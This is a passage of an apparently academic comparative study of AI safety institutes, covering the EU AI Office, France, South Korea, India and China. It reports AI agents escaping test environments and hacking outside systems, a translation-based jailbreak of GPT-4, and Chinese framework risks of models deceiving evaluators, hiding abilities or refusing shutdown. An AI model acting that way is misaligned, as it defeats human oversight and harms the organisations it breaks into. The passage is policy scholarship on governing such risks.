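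But the people who tried to influence the act did not all share that vision. Bakiner's 2023 study of 302 responses to the draft, which Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise, identified three matters on which the respondents' imaginaries clashed:

- what AI fundamentally is, and how it relates to society, politics and law;
- whether law can or should guide technological progress;
- how far the law should intervene in scientific and technological debates.

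These disagreements affect which laws people want. A company that sees AI as ordinary software has little reason to want a special law for it, while a campaigner who sees it as a way of exercising power over people may want a right to refuse it. Bakiner also found that respondents disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should shape regulation.

The respondents chose to write, and many had money or a cause at stake, so their papers are weak evidence of what most Europeans wanted. They also responded to a draft that predated ChatGPT and had no rules for general-purpose models. The study is therefore good evidence that several visions competed to shape the act, but it does not show what anyone wanted the EU to do about frontier AI.

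Lavorgna (2024), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence in EU law making*, found differing imaginaries in the debates on crime and security too. One of the fiercest arguments was about police use of live facial recognition. The European Parliament wanted to ban it in public places, and national governments wanted exceptions. The final act bans it, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Much of the act is a similar compromise, so it is hard to read as the expression of a single European imaginary.

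### An office inside the Commission

The Commission created the AI Office on 24 January 2024, several weeks after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act and before the EU had formally adopted it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives preparation for the new law as the main reason for the hurry. The Commission also wanted to help carry out the G7's Hiroshima process code of conduct, but the decision does not mention the Bletchley summit.

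The office has both technical and legal duties. It develops tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, especially very large ones with systemic risks, and watches for unforeseen dangers. It also collects complaints, investigates possible infringements and helps to prepare the Commission's decisions. A bad test result can therefore become evidence in a case against the developer, whereas testers at Britain's institute can tell ministers that a model is dangerous but have no rule to apply to it.

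The Commission also requires the office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI, partly by working with start-ups, to help the EU's competitiveness and growth. This is an odd task for an office that also investigates the industry. One possible explanation is the belief, held by the 2019 expert group, that trustworthiness helps AI sell. An equally good one is that the office belongs to the Commission's digital directorate, which had both funded and regulated digital technology for years.

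The office's host also determined its initial staffing and funding. The Commission planned to staff the office with officials who already worked on AI or could be moved from elsewhere in the directorate, and to fund it from an existing digital programme. By 2026 the office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The British institute has more than 100 technical specialists but no law to enforce, so the office has the strongest powers but fewer people to work out when to use them.

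### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The Commission's original proposal assumed that an AI product had an intended purpose, such as marking exams, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. After ChatGPT, negotiators added a chapter on such models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread widely and has a significant effect on the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it.

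Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has the same duties and must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

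Signatories must always assess four systemic risks.

| Risk in the Code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help with making or using such weapons |
| Loss of control | People becoming unable to oversee, correct or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Help with sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Large-scale or targeted distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour |

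They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not on the fixed list. This is surprising if a vision of rights shaped the mandate. The list is much closer to the risks named in the British institute's 2023 founding paper, which included weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

The drafting process probably explains the resemblance. The Commission asked independent experts to lead the drafting and invited companies, academics and campaigners to comment. Yoshua Bengio, whose international report had supplied the Canadian programme's first priorities, chaired one of the working groups. An international circle of AI researchers seems to have influenced this part of the European mandate more than the EU's older vision did.

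Under the Code, a developer first writes a safety framework and decides how much risk it will accept. It then evaluates its model, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and releases the model only if that risk is acceptable. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and updates a report on it for the AI Office.

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, strongly criticise this approach. They compared the Code with the act and the 2019 guidelines on points including the future each presents as desirable, whom it makes responsible and what it treats as a risk. They found a gradual shift from ethics as an open-ended public debate to ethics as paperwork, in which an AI system counts as trustworthy if its developer can describe, measure and audit it. They also argue that companies have become co-authors of the rules that bind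 them, and that talk of "human-centric" AI hides the conflicts between those companies and everyone else.

Their best evidence is that the 2019 group included social and environmental well-being among its requirements, whereas the Code deals almost entirely with technical risk. However, they go too far in claiming that the act never acknowledges the environmental impact of AI, since it requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption. Public debate also can't replace a technical test of whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen. But how much of that risk to accept is a political question, and under the Code the developer makes the first proposal.

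### Powers in force and a first test

Until August 2026, the Commission had to ask for access, much as Britain does. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had offered access, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for Mythos. Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began. Anthropic later offered access to the cybersecurity agency.

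The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now require documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough. If it finds a problem, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or order the developer to reduce the risk. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's annual global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Benzinga, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power*, 2026).

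A test case already existed. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

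The Commission's first formal step was to send questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. A body without legal powers could only have accepted the first documents or asked the companies again.

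Citing people who spoke to Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU. So far it has used its power to ask questions but has not announced a fine or restricted any model.

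The companies may have a good legal defence. The act requires developers to assess systemic risks from both developing and selling their most powerful models, but it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the act applies. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape during testing.

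The exemption makes sense for ordinary products, because a faulty toaster in a laboratory cannot start a fire in a customer's home. It also protects scientific freedom, which could have been reason enough for lawmakers to want it. But an AI agent with an internet connection can harm people outside the laboratory before anyone sells it. If the lawyers are right, a law modelled on product safety leaves a gap at the stage where loss of control may first appear.

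### What the law explains by itself

Much of the AI Office's mandate can be explained without a sociotechnical imaginary. The office can investigate companies because the act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Developers sell the same model in all 27 member states, so a single supervisor is more practical than 27. The Code exists because the act requires the office to encourage one, and its signatories have to consider fundamental rights because lawmakers included those rights in the definition of systemic risk.

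The EU's treaties let it harmonise rules for its internal market but leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. The Commission therefore could not simply have copied the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, whatever its vision for AI.

The treaties allow market rules for AI but do not require them, so they do not explain why the EU chose to legislate. A large internal market does not explain it either, since the United States has one but has passed no comparable law. The vision of trustworthy AI helps explain the choice, because it came before the law and lawmakers cited it, but the EU's long habit of regulating products might have been enough. If an imaginary becomes "institutionally stabilised" through law, as Jasanoff's definition allows, then the AI Act is both a rival explanation for the office's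 mandate and a result of the vision, which could have shaped the office through the law. The chapter on general-purpose models fits this account least well, because ChatGPT explains its addition better than anything in the 2019 guidelines.

### INESIA and the French idea of power

France has long linked AI with independence. In the 2018 report that Bareis and Katzenbach studied, the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani wanted France and Europe to avoid depending on American and Chinese technology, and named defence as a priority alongside health, transport and the environment. In November 2023 the French government joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the models underlying systems such as ChatGPT. It preferred codes of conduct, partly because it feared that strict rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral, a French company then months old. France eventually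 accepted the AI Act, after trying to weaken the chapter that gives the AI Office its most important powers.

The French government announced its own institute on 31 January 2025, shortly before hosting the Paris summit. The National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is a federation of existing public bodies, not a new legal entity. Its four members are the national metrology and testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, which gives regulators technical help with digital platforms (LNE, 2025). LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) also describes the institute's mission as bringing together specialists already at work.

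The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, leads INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, according to InDiplomacy. INESIA works on systemic risks to national security and on the performance and reliability of models, and it helps carry out AI regulation. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, said the institute would help people use AI with confidence.

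Ministers presented the institute as part of a plan to make France an AI power. In the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), they wrote of "taming" AI by involving workers, unions and citizens, and said the institute would create trust. They also called it a first in Europe, although Britain's institute was over a year old and the AI Office had been working in Brussels since 2024.

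France spent mainly on growth. According to a report on Vie publique, a government information site, the state invested €1.1 billion in the 2023–2025 phase of its AI strategy, which aimed to spread AI through the economy. In the government's *Le plan pour diffuser l’IA dans toutes les entreprises* (2025), the prime minister wanted France to be one of the leaders in AI and took pride in its more than 1,000 AI start-ups. France stressed independence more strongly the following year. In the Ministère des Armées et des Anciens combattants' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), the armed forces minister declared defence AI an essential security interest, as France prepared for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030.

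The EU and France have different visions of AI under the same law. The EU treats AI mainly as a product that companies may sell across the single market if they respect safety and rights. France also sees it as a source of national strength that the state should help build and protect. The visions overlap, since the AI Office promotes competitiveness and INESIA supports regulation, but they give the two bodies different priorities.

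The difference is partly legal as well as one of vision, because the treaties left national security to France, which allowed it to create an institute like INESIA. They did not require it to do so, however. Spain, under the same treaties, created an agency to supervise AI systems and put it under the ministry for digital affairs. France's decision to put its defence secretariat in charge fits the older French concern with independence, but the secretariat was also a natural choice because it already included the cybersecurity agency.

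Imitation and cost also help explain France's approach. *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*, by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, warned that France was falling behind Britain, the United States and Singapore, which had announced safety institutes. It recommended an AI authority, with an evaluation centre as a first step. A federation was cheaper and quicker to set up than a new authority, and the government could announce it in time for the summit.

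INESIA's members keep their own staff and expertise, but the institute cannot compel a developer to let it test a model. For general-purpose models, the AI Office has that power, under rules that France had tried to soften.

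## South Korea, India and China: three later bodies

France built its institute from existing organisations and presented it as part of a plan for national strength. South Korea, India and China had similar priorities when they adopted the British idea of a safety institute between November 2024 and February 2025, and none created a testing agency like Britain's. South Korean officials presented their institute to companies as a way to help them export. Indian officials connected safety with inclusion, while in China a group of well-connected experts wanted a body that could represent the country in international talks.

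### South Korea: help for exporters

South Korean governments have long treated technology as a means of national development, as Jasanoff and Kim found in their study of nuclear power. In December 2019 Moon Jae-in's government adopted a strategy to turn the country from an "IT power" into an "AI power", and predicted economic gains of up to 455 trillion won by 2030. His conservative successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted it to rank among the world's top three in AI by 2027, according to MLex's *South Korea to set up AI safety institute by November* (2024).

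South Korea's AI safety institute followed from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley summit. Yoon (2024) told other leaders that he wanted to expand the scope of the earlier talks (*Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*), and their joint declaration included innovation and inclusion alongside safety. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, then announced that the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) would house an AI safety institute. Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* quotes him praising the innovations of companies such as OpenAI and Google, but adding that "we cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society".

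By autumn, ministers were presenting safety as part of the AI race. Their September plan included the institute, the top-three target and a general AI law. A month later Lee's successor, Yoo Sang-im, called the next one or two years "a golden time" that would decide whether South Korea became a leader in AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

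South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology business district near Seoul and far from ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon. The Korea Times (2024) reported that it would lead national research on risks such as abuse and loss of control. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration had described the same two sources of harm, so the institute's stated focus was still the original one.

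The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, described it as a partner for companies and not a regulator, and promised "no obstacles for AI companies' overseas expansion", in the words of The Asia Business Daily. He also hoped the National Assembly would pass the AI law and that the law would be compatible with the EU's AI Act. South Korean companies that sell AI in Europe have to meet European rules anyway, so an institute that understands those rules could save them money.

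The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously a month later, less than two weeks after impeaching Yoon for declaring martial law. The act has been in force since 22 January 2026 and gives the science ministry a legal basis for running the institute. Companies have extra duties if their AI has a high impact on people's lives, for example in health care or hiring. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry enforces the law, so the institute can keep its supporting role.

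Yoon's opponent Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025 and kept both the institute and the ambition to reach the top three in AI. This continuity is better evidence of a national vision than anything in the American case, where the mandate changed with the president. But the Seoul summit better explains why South Korea created the institute, because most governments want to lead in AI and that ambition alone does not lead them to create one.

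Much of the rest is explained by the institute's host, ETRI, which supplies South Korean industry with technology. ETRI helped develop the country's digital telephone exchanges in the 1980s and its mobile networks in the 1990s. In 2026 it announced that its researchers had led the work on an international standard for testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, from the same series as the one Singapore proposed that April. The work took more than five years, so ETRI had started it well before it housed a safety institute. Like Japan's industry ministry, ETRI is itself a product of the older vision, so the host's influence is hard to separate from the vision's.

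The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. In August 2025 ETRI began work in one of five teams that the science ministry had chosen to build South Korean foundation models, a project it describes as securing the nation's AI sovereignty. Because the institute is part of ETRI, it might have to judge a model that ETRI helped to build, or a rival's. Its joint tests of AI agents with Singapore's institute showed that it can produce unflattering results, but the two institutes did not name the models they tested.

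### India: inclusion, languages and local harms

The government think tank NITI Aayog published India's first national AI strategy in 2018, with the slogan "AI for All". The strategy focused on health care, farming, education, cities and transport. NITI Aayog hoped India would become a "garage" where companies developed AI for other developing countries.

Narendra Modi's cabinet funded this vision in March 2024, when it approved about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Most of the money was for computing power, start-ups and research. "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of the mission's seven pillars, but its share was only about 205 million rupees, or 0.2 percent.

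The institute grew out of that pillar. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's scope. The government had already selected projects on subjects like explaining AI decisions and auditing algorithms.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the institute on 30 January 2025. In its release (Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, 2025), the government promises a "techno-legal approach", Indian officials' term for combining technical tools with legal rules. The release lists eight projects, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.

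IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke model", in which the mission runs a central hub, and universities and companies join it to take on projects. Vaishnaw also announced that researchers and companies would get access to more than 18,000 graphics processors, and that India would build its own foundation model. DeepSeek had released its R1 model ten days earlier, and Modi was about to co-chair the Paris summit, so those events probably influenced the timing more than the 2018 strategy did.

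Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, point out that India and France both announced their institutes without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. India's projects dealt with privacy, bias and explanation instead. Vision IAS's *Designing India’s AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study aid for civil service candidates, adds linguistic diversity, social and economic conditions, and unequal access to technology. It is a second-hand source, but its description is consistent with the projects the government chose. A model trained on little text in some of the 22 languages listed in the Indian constitution may give a farmer wrong advice about a pesticide, which an Indian official would consider a safety problem.

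The older vision of AI for everyone explains India's choice of research topics better than its small budget does. The budget can explain why India relied on universities, but Canada's programme also gave academics small grants, and several of those funded research on keeping advanced AI under human control. However, officials had selected most of India's projects before the institute existed, so the institute partly inherited its agenda from the mission.

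India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 moved a little closer to the British list by including loss of control among the risks. But they recommended that India develop its own way of assessing risk, based on evidence of actual harm. Like the American preference for "demonstrable" risks, this approach favours harms that have already happened.

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. Britain had called its summit the AI Safety Summit, and France had chosen the name AI Action Summit. One of the seven working groups in New Delhi dealt with safe and trusted AI. Others covered science, social inclusion and access to computing power. The government's Press Information Bureau describes the group on human capital as working towards equitable training in AI skills, with "broad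 participation across regions and socio-economic groups".

The institute was a minor part of this programme. A month after the summit, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as building "safety, security, and trust among diverse stakeholders", next to an account of rules requiring social media platforms to remove misinformation and deepfakes.

### Is frontier risk a rich country's priority?

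India's approach rests on a serious argument that officials and researchers in many developing countries share. A handful of American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, so a poorer country can do little to change them, but simpler systems are already hurting its citizens. In 2024 journalists reported that an automated system in the state of Telangana had wrongly denied poor families subsidised food. An official with a few million dollars to spend might reasonably start with such systems, and might suspect that strict rules on advanced AI would mainly protect the countries that already have it.

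One reply is that the harm from advanced AI would spread beyond the countries that built it. The World Health Organization estimated that India had 4.7 million more deaths than normal in the first two years of the COVID pandemic, a figure the Indian government disputes. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, countries with crowded cities and weak hospitals could suffer most. Hundreds of millions of Indians also depend on digital systems for identification and payments, which makes the country an attractive target for cyberattacks.

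Work on languages can also reduce frontier risk. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, and Singapore's testers later found signs that safeguards were weaker outside English. A model that refuses to explain in English how to grow a pathogen but answers in Assamese puts people everywhere at risk. Few British or American testers could discover this flaw, but an Indian university could do so fairly cheaply.

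The countries do not divide neatly by wealth either. Singapore is one of the richest countries, yet its institute's description of its work leaves out biological weapons. China calls itself a developing country, and its leaders now speak publicly about losing control of AI. Having companies that build frontier models seems to matter more than being rich. Poverty is therefore a stronger argument about who should pay for testing than about who is in danger. India could leave the most expensive tests to others and still insist on seeing the results.

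### China: a network that speaks for the country abroad

In 2017 the Chinese government published the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also promised that China would "actively participate in global governance of AI", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes.

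The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) serves the second of these aims, and its name reflects the first. It launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Its eight members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua, said the association had government support. In mid-2025 it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's.

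Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of scientists and policy experts, some of whom had worked with Western researchers on catastrophic risk. One of them, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, warned a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. The British and American institutes gave the group a model to copy. By late 2024 rival organisations in Beijing and Shanghai hoped to become China's institute, and creating a network meant the government did not have to choose between them. The network also let China take part in international discussions without putting new limits on its own companies.

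The founders had good domestic reasons to put "development" beside "safety". Balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's central political formulas, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI gave equal weight to development and *anquan*. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang explained the official view by saying that drivers on a motorway cannot accelerate with confidence unless their brakes work (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* quotes the speech). The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, reversing the order in its English name.

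The word "development" in the association's name is fairly good evidence that an older vision shaped it, because a body that existed only to discuss catastrophic risk with foreigners would not have needed the word. One could object that almost any Chinese organisation in this field would have used the same formula. The membership is a little more informative. It includes the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research centre under the industry ministry that had done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues think the centre may be there to represent industry, or simply to provide administrative support.

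The founding text, which the association presented in Paris, is more explicit about extreme danger than most. In it, the association calls for international cooperation against terrorists' use of AI and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. In the English version, it also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In the Chinese version, it proposes early warnings but not thresholds, which would be a firmer commitment. The last of its six proposals is for leading AI countries to help others with infrastructure and safety testing.

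### What the members test

The association does not test models, but some of its members do. They check for outputs that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image, and for dangers familiar to British testers, such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for frontier risks with Inspect, the British institute's free software.

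CAICT runs tests that companies can sign up for. In 2026 it planned to assess models in June and July, issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that an earlier round found most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. That finding is useful and reflects somewhat poorly on Chinese developers, but a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register.

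China's 2023 rules legally require providers of generative AI to assess its security, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. China's AI safety body has no part in enforcing these rules.

### The frontier risks in Chinese documents

Chinese officials now describe frontier risks in detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in a safety framework that China's main AI standards body issued in September 2025. Seven months earlier, Fu had defended open-source models, a Chinese speciality, by arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

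The same standards body published TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The risks it lists include:

- models that acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse to shut down;
- agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task;
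- people with little skill using AI to carry out complex cyberattacks;
- AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

TC260 also describes models that broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores, probably a reference to the incidents that American companies disclosed in July 2026. It wants international agreement on guidelines for catastrophic risks. But it calls innovation the "first priority", and it lists other countries' export controls among the security risks because they could cut off China's supply of chips. British and American testers would not call export controls an AI safety risk. Including them makes sense only if *anquan* covers national self-sufficiency, as it does in the older Chinese vision.

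China's leaders have used similar language. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 that humanity could lose control of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In July, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" in his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai, quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Officials from more than 100 countries and international organisations attended. In the conference's official statement, published in Beijing Review as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (2026), the chair called for a balance between development and security and for developing countries to share equally in AI's benefits.

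The effect of these warnings on practice is harder to judge. In late 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control of human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it judged this unlikely to happen soon. The 2026 framework is not mandatory, although the legal scholar Wen Yuheng expects regulators to use it as a benchmark (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). In an interview in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre acknowledged that China still lacked regular expert testing of models' guardrails. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly finds that Beijing has no frontier-risk evaluator with real authority.

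CnAISDA has not filled that gap. In July 2026 it brought more than 70 people to a private meeting in Shanghai, including visitors from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea. Yao presented his team's work on automated evaluation and named three categories of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). CnAISDA still describes itself as "representing China".

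Its members may have more influence separately. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs a new group on AI safety standards, with vice-chairs from CAICT and a police research institute. If the group requires tests for the risks in the framework, Chinese developers will have to take those risks more seriously.

### The label and the purpose

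Each of the three bodies was launched around the time of an international meeting. South Korea's institute opened within a week of its director's trip to San Francisco for the launch of the institutes' network, India announced its institute less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the Chinese experts launched their body at the summit itself. Each country wanted a recognisable counterpart to the institutes abroad, and could create one cheaply by giving existing organisations a new name or an extra task.

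The safety label was easier to copy than the original purpose. To test the strongest models before their release, as Britain does, a government needs specialists, secret knowledge about weapons and developers willing to cooperate. India had set aside about $2.5 million for all its work on safe and trusted AI, and the Chinese association had no testers. South Korea's institute does test AI, but its director promised to help companies, whereas British ministers had promised to prevent surprises. Fear of losing control of AI also spread, in China as far as the president, but the Chinese body with the safety label still cannot require any company to submit a model for testing.

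## How far imaginaries explain the differences

Between November 2023 and February 2025, nine countries and the European Union each gained a body that does some of the work of an AI safety institute. Copying explains why there are so many of these bodies, but not why they differ on nearly every point in this table.

| Body | Earlier vision | First stated purpose | Risks named first | Host | Yearly budget | Power over developers | New names |
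|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Lead in AI and its governance, with few rules | Minimise surprise from advances in AI | Weapons, cyberattacks, social harms, loss of control | Technology department, then Cabinet Office | About $80 million | None | One |
| US | National leadership, voluntary standards | Advance the science of AI safety | National security, public safety, individual rights | NIST | $10 million | None | Two |
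| Japan | Society 5.0, human-centred AI | Study evaluation standards and methods | None in the founding announcement | IPA, under the industry ministry | Unclear (about 30 staff) | None | None |
| Singapore | A trusted place to build and test AI | Fill gaps in the science of AI safety | Research areas only | University research centre, with IMDA | Unclear | None | None |
| Canada | Scientific excellence, responsible AI | Support research on AI risks | Disinformation, cybersecurity breaches, election interference | Industry department, with CIFAR and the National Research Council | About C$10 million | None | None |
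| EU | Trustworthy AI in a single market | Prepare for the AI Act | Systemic risks of general-purpose models | European Commission | Unclear (€46.5 million for set-up) | Can demand documents and access | None |
| France | AI as national strength | Bring existing evaluators together | Systemic risks to national security | Defence secretariat and economy ministry | Unclear | None | None |
| South Korea | Become an "AI power" | Lead research on risks, help companies | Abuse, loss of control | ETRI | Unclear | None | None |
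| India | AI for everyone | Combine technical tools with law | Privacy, bias, unexplained decisions | IndiaAI Mission | About $0.5 million | None | None |
| China | Lead the world in AI by 2030 | Represent China abroad | Terrorist use, spread of dangerous models, catastrophic risk | Eight member organisations | None of its own in mid-2025 | None | None |

The budgets are only roughly comparable. The British figure is derived from an ABC News estimate that the American centre receives about an eighth as much. The Indian figure is one year's share of the funding for all work on safe and trusted AI, not just the institute.

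An earlier vision explains a feature in this table only if the vision appears in documents older than the institute and predicts the feature when ordinary causes would not. At least six ordinary causes could apply.

### What the rival explanations predict

If the host agency's established practices determine the mandate, an institute should do what its host already did, and continue when politicians rename it. The American centre fits this explanation well. NIST describes its "super intelligence" efforts, on a web page created in 2017, as research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices, which is roughly what it does for any technology. Singapore's early interest in data leaks also fits, since its institute began as a centre for privacy technology. Britain fits badly, because ministers assembled a new team instead of using established laboratories that could have done the job.

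The presence of leading AI companies might lead a government to test more, because it has more to test and can easily reach the developers, or less, because it doesn't want to burden an important industry. The United States has most of the leading companies and a small institute, while Britain has fewer and a large one. China also has leading developers, but its safety association tests nothing. This explanation works better in a narrower form, which is that countries without such companies depend on foreign developers for access. That dependence limits what an institute can do but doesn't determine what its government wants from it.

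The prediction that existing law determines an institute's powers is nearly right. Only the EU's body can compel developers, and it can do so only because the AI Act allows it. Such a law isn't enough on its own, since South Korea has one but its science ministry kept the enforcement powers and left the institute with a supporting role.

Testing the strongest models is expensive, so governments short of money and skilled staff can be expected to write guidance or fund outside researchers instead. Japan and Canada fit this pattern. But the American centre tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic on about $10 million a year, so a small budget limits the amount of testing without ruling it out.

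Changes of government only partly explain changes in the institutes' names and purposes. Britain and the United States are the only countries that renamed their institutes, and both first did so soon after a different party took power. However, South Korea's institute kept its name and purpose after the presidency passed to the opposing party in June 2025, and the United States gave its institute a third name without another change of government.

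Imitation and alliance should produce similar names, launch dates close to summits and a shared vocabulary, all of which are easy to find. Copying also affected content. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that NIST's risk framework influenced Japan's AI guidelines, from which the Japanese institute took its six elements of safety. Part of this list may therefore have American origins, even though it looks like an expression of Society 5.0.

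Imitation competes less with imaginaries as an explanation than the other five do, because countries can copy the same thing for different reasons. In *Panacea or Diagnosis?*, Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff (2017) studied how Britain, Portugal and Singapore each imported the "MIT model" of innovation. They concluded that each country had first diagnosed its own problem and then treated the model as the cure, so the three versions were not variations on one solution to a common problem.

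According to Hendriks and colleagues, Britain used the model for a concentrated project at Cambridge meant to restore British leadership. Portugal wanted a nationwide network to overcome its perceived backwardness, and Singapore wanted global alliances to compensate for its size. Britain's safety institute is again a concentrated group of experts, intended to keep the country in the lead, and Singapore's connects a small state with larger ones.

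The comparison with the institutes is an inference, but the study has an advantage over official speeches because it described these national habits six years before the first institute was founded, so the descriptions were not written to explain the institutes. The match is still loose. A small trading state has good reasons to look for foreign partners whatever it imagines about technology, and two matches out of ten institutes could be a coincidence.

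### Four comparisons

The American centre offers the clearest comparison because its purpose changed in 2025 while its host, budget and neighbouring companies did not. The new president is the best explanation for the change. If the purpose had come from a vision shared by the whole nation, it should have survived the election.

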